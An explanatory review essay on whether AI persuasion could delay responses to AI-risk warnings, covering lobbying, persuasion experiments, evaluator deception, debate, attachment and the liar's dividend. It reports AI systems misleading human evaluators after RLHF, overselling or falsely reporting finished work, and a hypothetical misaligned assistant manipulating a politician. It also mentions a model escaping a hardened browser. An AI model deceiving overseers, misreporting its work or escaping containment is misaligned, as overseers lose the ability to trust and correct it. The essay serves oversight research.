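Bramoullé and Orset's *Manufacturing doubt* (2018) presents an economic model of how a persuader might slow a government down. The government means well but sets policy according to what citizens believe is good for them. An industry can pay for reports that make its activity look harmless, and citizens don't realise that it is misleading them. The industry can therefore change policy without convincing any officials. This depends on public opinion driving policy, so it wouldn't apply where specialists decide alone.

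The size of *r* is much harder to establish. Research on Waxman–Markey, a US climate bill that failed to become law, gives one rough guide. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. In the rate model, that drop corresponds to an *r* of about 0.32, which is close to the invented 0.3 only by coincidence. Human lobbyists with large budgets caused the drop. Firms on both sides lobbied, and those that expected to gain from the bill spent more, but emLab, a research group that took part in the study, reports that the opponents were more effective.

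Other research on lobbying suggests a far smaller number. Kang estimated a model of lobbying over US energy policies and found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. For a bill with a 55% chance of passing, that would put *r* at about 0.001. Waxman–Markey may be a better guide to a fight over restricting AI than the average energy policy is, because it was a major bill on which firms had a great deal to gain or lose. But if Kang's figure were right, persuasion would leave the chance of acting within 12 months unchanged at 70%.

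## How persuasive are AI systems, in experiments and outside them?

The lobbying figures come from people persuading other people. How much AI could add depends on how far a conversation with an AI system changes someone's mind, and on whether people have such conversations. Experiments have measured this change quite well, at least for members of the public. The evidence from ordinary use is newer and much less impressive.

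### How far one conversation moves people

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. The researchers had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. Their preprint reports 76,977 participants across three experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives a lower figure of more than 42,000, probably because some people took part more than once. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points. For two models, the researchers also compared a conversation to a 200-word message from the same model, and the conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive.

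The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

Choosing a president is a harder test, since many voters have already made up their minds. In a *Nature* paper published at the same time, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates in three national elections. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the paper, each participant in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

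The results varied a lot by country. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to the researchers' press release, as reprinted by The Good Men Project. That was about four times the effect of television-style advertisements in the previous two elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard more about their candidates. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard, but they had also agreed to listen.

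Neither set of experiments shows whether a skilled person would have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the best natural persuaders, and hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also included professional canvassers, who had already had a median of about 10,000 conversations.

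| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead uses the AI's results from the coaching experiment alone, where it did slightly better.) In the experiments with debaters and members of the public, even the best individual human moved people by only an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

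In the donation experiment, the researchers compared 18 canvassers with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at raising money for Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had already collected more than £800,000. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extends to behaviour, at least when little is at stake.

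### Why chatbots outdo people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that telling the models to supply facts and evidence helped most. That instruction produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the models personal information about the participants never added more than 1 point, despite the common fear that AI will study each person and find the argument that works on them.

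Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined why the AI was more persuasive than humans. The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared.

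Coaching the debaters did much less to close the gap than slowing down did. Over eight hours, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the resulting improvement of 1 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but made OpenAI's GPT less persuasive.

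The other large factor is *post-training*, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a huge body of text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training, and one moved people's views 3.5 points more than the other. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

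Small groups can also make models more persuasive themselves. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest AI companies would therefore not stop a lobby group or a foreign government from building a persuasive chatbot.

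The gains in persuasiveness came with a drop in accuracy. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The errors more likely occur because a model asked for two dozen facts runs out of good ones. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the election chatbots also got facts wrong despite instructions to be truthful.

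People are poor at catching these errors. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Researchers quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) warn that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, so checking every claim may not be enough either.

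### How long the change lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades within weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift in the election experiments remained some weeks later.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer to follow up, a median of 10 months after the conversations. By then, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

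How much this matters depends on how long the response takes. OpenAI's response to Astra was quick enough that a single conversation at the start could still have had some influence at the end. If a law takes 22 months, that influence would fade before the end, and a persuader would have to keep coming back. But some decisions happen on a single day. If a persuader reaches enough members of a parliament the week before a vote and the bill fails, it may not return for years, even if those members have changed their minds again by the summer.

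### Getting people to listen

All of these participants had agreed to have a conversation, and nearly all were paid for it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. An ordinary experiment guarantees that they receive it. Simon argues that persuasiveness is the easy part and that the bottleneck is getting someone's attention.

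Velez and colleagues tested both steps in the experiment that produced the shift of 0.36 standard deviations from one open conversation about a universal basic income. They built a chatbot service much like the commercial ones and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks, so that the voters would come to trust it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to slip in a sentence or two against the person's own view of a basic income whenever a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. Everyone else used the normal version, and 632 of them had the open conversation at the end.

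Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation did. It moved the imaginary ballot by 1 point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation, and that 1-point shift could easily have been chance.

Part of the trouble was finding an opening. After five weeks, only a third of the group had met the subject at all. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, and even so, 40% of the group never encountered a mention. But this explains less of the failure than one might expect. Being in the secret group raised a person's chance of having a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

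0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

So failing to reach people halved the effect, and the weaker persuasion that people did receive cut it by a further factor of about five. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about a basic income in a secret conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Some of the effect had probably also faded by the final survey. Simon's bottleneck is real, but in this experiment holding people's attention on the subject was harder than reaching them.

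A company could make its chatbot push harder, but it would risk losing users and being caught. Even with this mild version, users were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues also expect that outside auditors could detect the slant, since it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

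Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had strong reasons to use AI to persuade voters. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reviewed the results and found very little evidence that it worked. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

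That evidence is weak on its own. Polls go wrong for many reasons, the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied, and that between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters, that would be 170 to 340 people. Even if each conversation were as effective as the open one in the basic income experiment, the campaign would gain between 36 and 71 votes.

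Tadepalli also looks at secret influence campaigns from abroad. In OpenAI's first report on the subject, published in 2024, none of five operations using its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. The report predates the models that beat the debaters, but these operations had so few readers that better arguments would not have helped them.

People could bring up politics with a chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up almost 6%, which is still a large number of conversations. But Velez and colleagues suspect that the people who start these conversations are the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade.

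### People who cannot ignore the message

The midterm evidence counts against a plan to delay the response to a warning by changing the minds of millions of voters. It is much less relevant to a plan aimed at the few hundred people who handle the warning. A regulator has to read the submissions of the companies it regulates, and an evaluator has to read the output of the model under test. An executive who asks an assistant to summarise a safety report has chosen the topic and wants the answer. All of these people are almost certain to receive the message, so the plan's success depends on whether they accept it.

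A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. Before the main study, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave some of them a balanced account and had instructions to present social media more favourably to others. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the secret campaign on basic income, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An official who asks an assistant for a briefing would be in much the same position, but would know more about the subject and have more at stake.

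Knowledge of an issue gives some protection, but perhaps not much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew a lot about an issue and 7.0 points among people who knew little. The better-informed group were members of the public who felt familiar with a topic in British politics, not specialists.

The AI's lead might also shrink in an official setting, because it came from writing faster than the debaters, whom the researchers had prevented from pasting in prepared text. A trade association with six weeks to answer a government consultation doesn't need to write 294 words in a second. Its staff can include as many facts as they like, so AI would mainly make the document cheaper to produce. The lead should last longer where officials talk to an assistant live, but even there they usually hear from the other side as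 well, which nobody in these experiments did.

Officials can also check what they read, which the participants had little reason to do. But if verifying one claim took 15 minutes, checking the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take more than nine hours, so an official would lose a working day even if they rejected the argument.

No published experiment appears to have tested AI persuasion on officials, executives or safety evaluators who had a safety decision to make. In the closest field experiment, researchers sent AI-written letters to American state legislators and recorded only whether they replied. None of the persuasion experiments described here measured whether persuasion delayed a decision. Researchers could test this directly by giving regulators a realistic result, such as the one for Astra, randomly assigning them a neutral or a slanted assistant, and recording what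 they decided and how long they took.

### Opinions about AI itself

Similarly, no published experiment seems to have measured whether a conversation with an AI system changes how dangerous people think AI is, or how strictly they want governments to regulate it.

Velez and colleagues chose to study basic income partly because AI companies have an interest in it, as a possible answer to unemployment caused by AI, and partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. Rules for testing AI models may be similar in both respects. If so, public opinion on them should be easier to shift than opinion on Trump. People might also discount what an AI system tells them about AI, as they would a tobacco company's view of smoking, but the study can't show whether they do.

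Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the same survey question to ask 241 models from 33 developers how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts.

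A one-in-ten chance of extinction is not reassuring, so models that give this answer would not obviously encourage delay. The agreement between them might matter more than the number, because officials who consulted five different assistants could think they had five independent opinions.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing persuasion about AI policy. In its game, a persuader must get another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. In one of the five scenarios, the proposals differ in their effects on the safety and control of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the other player doesn't know four of them. In the basic version, learning two particular facts would lead that player to choose the persuader's proposal, while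 learning all four would lead to a different choice. The persuader can therefore win without saying anything false, by revealing only those two facts.

OpenAI's o3 model did no better than chance at persuading a strictly rational computer program when it had to infer the program's information and preferences. It did better than human persuaders at persuading people, including those choosing according to their real views, but this advantage was statistically clear only when it was shown information about the other player's knowledge and values. The main results combine all five scenarios, so they don't show whether AI policy is easier or harder to argue about than the other topics.

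Personal information helped here, although it had added almost nothing in the large British experiments. It may have helped by showing the persuader which facts to leave out. Somebody trying to influence a regulator would often have such information, because regulators publish their reasoning and give speeches about their priorities.

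## Can AI systems win over the people who are meant to check them?

Checking an AI system often means reading what it has written, such as an answer, a program or a report on its work. If this writing wrongly convinces evaluators that there is no problem, they may never raise a warning, and the response to the danger will start late. Several studies, unlike the experiments on voters, have tested people whose task was to judge whether an AI system was right.

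### Trust in a system that is usually right

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing imagines a politician whose AI assistant is trying to discredit a longtime adviser. The politician once dismissed the assistant's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. So when the assistant reports that the adviser is secretly working against the politician, the claim seems like its earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true. A think tank report and a flood of emails from constituents support the claim, although AI influenced both. When the politician asks for the case against it, the assistant offers the weakest counterarguments available.

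In this scenario, the assistant doesn't need a brilliant argument to win people's trust. Trusting it has worked before, colleagues trust it too, and anyone who insists on checking everything will fall behind rivals who don't. According to Rushing, people may therefore never examine the few claims that matter.

Random checks can easily miss misleading recommendations when these are rare. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 5 of them misleading, and an overseer checks 50 at random. There is only about a 23% chance that those 50 include a misleading one. Otherwise, the overseer finds no problems and has a reason to check less in future. Checking the most important recommendations would work better, if the overseer can tell which those are.

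People already let AI errors through in this way. A commenter on the essay points to a British case in which police argued for keeping an Israeli football team's fans away from a match. The police cited an earlier visit by the team that an AI tool had made up. Apparently no AI was trying to mislead anyone, so this weakness in human checking doesn't depend on AI systems having bad aims.

The scenario in Rushing's essay assumes AI systems that outperform humans at every job people can do remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold. It also assumes that these systems are trying to make people believe specific falsehoods and may collude with one another. Even then, Rushing expects them to convince most people only of slightly crazy things, not that 1 + 1 = 3.

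Another commenter objects that the essay isn't really about persuasion, and would call the problem a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence". The commenter compares AI systems to human technical advisers, who often have biases, such as exaggerating the threats in their field. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, and democracies have survived it. The commenter expects much the same with AI unless events become so hard to follow that leaders have to defer on almost everything.

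Rushing agrees that the AI may not need to be especially good at persuasion, but finds the comparison with human advisers too reassuring. A human adviser has trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and they still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI assistant could advise a whole government and also summarise the documents that people would use to check its advice.

The commenter seems to be right about the name, since most of the scenario describes what the literature on this subject calls deference. The difference matters in practice because a test of how far a chatbot shifts opinions will miss a system that people believe without any argument, and making such a system less eloquent would not help. Making it more accurate could worsen the problem, because it would then deserve more trust on average and people would check it less. The timing also differs, since AI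 systems can already out-argue expert humans, while Rushing's kind of deference requires systems that are better than people at nearly everything.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

People find it hardest to avoid deferring to a system when they can't quickly check its answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what evaluators do in that position in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the usual version of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

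The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

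| Task and training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, rewarded for general appeal to users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, rewarded for convincing arguments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But its code was harder to read, and even faulty programs often passed the tests they wrote. On the stories, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments had fewer contradictions.

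Researchers often cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as a natural example of training that teaches a model to fool its overseers, but it is weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious bugs in the study's code. The model in training had to answer questions about stories, but the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never received the story. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound right.

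Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers replied that withholding the story from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article either.

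The critique removes much of the evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. It does not overturn the finding that people approved far more wrong answers once a model had learned to satisfy a judge that couldn't check its answers. Overseers will be in that judge's position whenever an AI system's work is too long or difficult for them to verify. Because of the bugs, it is unclear how often developers train models under such conditions.

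Newer systems show signs of something similar. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience rather than a measurement. Still, if an evaluator had such a system run a safety test and write up the results, the report might omit a needed warning.

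### When a second AI argues the other side

More persuasive AI can also make evaluators more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two AI debaters the same story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who had not read the story then picked an answer. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

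To make the models more persuasive, the researchers had them draft several versions of each argument and used another model to choose the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive. In a debate, the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, probably because the story supported that answer. A single adviser with the wrong answer had no opponent to point out what it had omitted.

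Human judges also did better with a debate, but they had a tool that real overseers may lack. It checked the debaters' quotations against the story, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

Later experiments used real subjects on which the judges could already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start from a mistaken belief. The table gives the share of correct human judgements before and after the AI's arguments. (For Khan and colleagues, the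 "before" figure comes from judges who had only the question and the possible answers.)

| Study | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The single adviser was especially harmful to people who initially agreed with the scientific consensus. In the COVID-19 study, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against their initial belief. An evaluator who correctly spots a danger and then hears only the AI system's argument that it is harmless would be in a similar position.

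Debate is only a partial remedy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people were wrong more than 40% of the time after reading a debate. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Using weaker AI models as judges was less dependable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

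Rushing raises a different problem, which is what officials will do when two AI systems they trust disagree. They might work out which is right, but they might also stop trusting both or be unable to decide. Indecision may delay the response as much as believing the wrong system.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, the AI was following instructions to argue for an answer. An evaluator who asks for a summary gives no such instruction, so it matters whether models try to persuade people without being told to.

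The Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 claims, while another model recorded any attempt. One group of claims is about getting around rules and safeguards, for example that the user should give the AI full access to a computer system. Many leading models of the time tried to persuade the user to do even plainly harmful things, such as join a terrorist group. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. Google responded to the findings, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics less often, by more than 50 percentage points.

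These results concern whether models obey an instruction to persuade, so they bear mainly on people who use AI to influence an overseer. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, without that instruction. When a simulated user expressed doubt about a claim about undermining control, the model argued for the claim anyway 25% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model on about 1,000 honest arguments about harmless subjects. Its rate for undermining control rose to 33%, and its rate for conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. Training it on deliberately malicious answers raised the two rates more, to 59% and 70%.

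In one example, a user said that legal constraints on AI were necessary, and the original model largely agreed. After the training on harmless subjects, the model replied that such constraints can hold back progress, especially for smaller companies. Nobody had asked the model to make this argument, which is ordinary enough that an official might hear it from a colleague without alarm. A company that trained an assistant to sell products could conceivably produce the same side effect, though the study covers one small model and did not measure whether anybody changed their mind.

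*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In simulated everyday conversations with five models, 7,654 of 7,657 replies used at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. But the most common technique was "logical appeal", and the study also counted citing evidence and offering encouragement. A good safety report would qualify as persuasive by that standard, so the study gives little reason to think that models are steering people towards a particular view.

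### Attachment to an AI system

People may also resist restricting an AI system because they have grown fond of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how such attachment develops, run by the UK AI Security Institute and university researchers. The researchers altered a model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and showed an interest in the relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had one conversation.

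At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with a warm version ended, a sign of attachment, and this sadness increased over the month. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. The month of conversations did not clearly improve people's emotional or social health.

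The effects that matter most for oversight were mixed. Warmth raised reliance, including acting on the AI's advice, by only 2.7 points, and people did not find the warm versions more helpful. Conversations about personal and emotional subjects raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with conversations about politics. An evaluator may spend far more time with a model than these participants did, but most of their conversations will presumably be about work.

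A month with a warm version also increased people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect. People who think a system can suffer may be less willing to shut it down or alter it, even if it never asks them not to. The trial did not test this, or the possibility Gausen mentions that an AI system could use the rapport it has built to persuade someone more effectively.

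Users' attachment to an AI model has already changed one company's plans. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some describing the model as a friend, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

This case is limited evidence about oversight. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to move its users to a newer product, not because a test had revealed a danger, so the protests did not block the response to a warning. The protesters were also customers, and a company has commercial reasons to listen to customers that a regulator doesn't have. Finally, people can become attached to a model and want it back because they enjoy its company, even if it hasn't persuaded them of anything.

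The case makes it plausible that users would also object if a model were withdrawn for safety reasons. The company might then have to choose between angering them and leaving a dangerous model in use while it looked for a compromise. It would probably find it easier to withdraw the model if it could publish a clear test result.

### Checks that don't rely on the system's own account

Rushing suggests that outside researchers should test whether models tell the truth, and publicise any lies prominently enough for governments to notice. To make it harder for copies of an AI system to coordinate a lie, governments could also avoid giving them all access to one large shared memory. Rushing doubts that any of these measures would be enough against the very capable systems in the essay, but they should be easier to apply to today's systems.

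One commenter expects AI developers to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned. That would limit the models' influence, but it would also leave the answer to companies with a financial interest in it, which is another reason to want evaluators who don't work for them.

Outside evaluators need independent evidence as well as an independent employer. In Rushing's story, six sources corroborate the lie about the adviser, but all six trace back in some way to the same AI. An evaluation team could make the same mistake if it relied on the developer's summary or used the model under test to analyse the test results.

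Some tests produce evidence that a model cannot explain away. When the AI model Astra broke out of a hardened browser, the evaluators could see that the attack worked, whatever Astra might have written about it. Such tests are most useful for assessing dangerous abilities. Evaluators have no equally direct test of a model's goals, so they may have to rely more on its explanations.

Independent checks also leave less time to respond to a warning, even when the system has been honest. Overseers can reduce the risk from this delay by restricting a system while they check it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

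## Can AI change how a warning is interpreted?

Even if evaluators find that an AI system is dangerous and warn others, ministers, company directors and the public still have to decide what the warning means. People struggled to interpret warnings long before AI, and research on surprise attacks and wars explains why.

### Why one warning can have several meanings

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, which had never known so much about an enemy. According to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, she concluded that officials had too many irrelevant signals to pick out the useful ones. News about Japan competed with news about Europe, most signals could mean several things, and American forces had already gone on alert three times that year. Analysts tended to notice what fitted their expectations.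 The few officials who saw the most secret Japanese messages had no time to study them, and each assumed the others would interpret them the same way.

The CIA reviewer thought postwar improvements in American intelligence had fixed many of these weaknesses. That is less reassuring for warnings about AI, because many people have to interpret them without help from trained analysts.

A warning also has to persuade. In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, and three colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated on better prediction and neglected the question of when policymakers notice a warning, accept it, prioritize it and respond.

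*Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) applied these ideas to Covid-19. Senior officials constantly hear warnings, usually with a request for money, so they learn to look for the interest behind a claim and may mistake a warning for manipulation. Some American officials seem to have discounted early warnings about the virus because they suspected political bias over China. European officials had planned for flu, and many remembered that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. Officials are more likely to believe someone they know personally, who has a good record and shares their political outlook. It also helps if the warning comes with something they can do immediately.

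Anyone who wants to weaken a warning can use these findings to do so without disputing any facts. They can question the warner's motives, compare the danger to a milder one that people remember, or make the proposed remedy look impossible. AI could make this easier, and even an honest assistant could accidentally weaken a warning by using a familiar but misleading comparison.

Doubt can also help officials by stopping them from acting on a false alarm. *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* also criticises people who judge past decisions with hindsight and forget that prevention has costs and can create new risks. Doubt shortens the effective warning interval only when the warning is sound.

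### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The most direct way to undermine a warning is to deny that its evidence is real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit liars get when convincing fakes make it plausible to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. People can also mistake real recordings for fakes without a liar's help. According to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*, AI-generated videos spread so widely during the 2026 Iran war that people took a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake.

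Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how much politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as false, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians saying something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others read an invented statement dismissing the story as false. One version appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

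When the story was in writing, the two statements raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became more favourable. When the story was on video, the statements produced a clear gain in only one of four tests.

It is less certain that people believed the denials. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician had made the remark. When the politician stayed silent, 44% thought he or she had, compared with 35% or 36% after a denial. The earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear fall in belief, so politicians may gain from denials partly for other reasons, such as appearing willing to stand up to the media.

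It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from the existence of fakes. In the remaining experiment, calling the story fake raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians issued plain denials long before deepfakes. Those denials may work better now than they used to, but the experiment could not test this.

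Video may also be losing its advantage. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Participants who then read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology instead. This comparison makes the lie look more effective than it is, because an apology admits the offence. Greater suspicion that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap.

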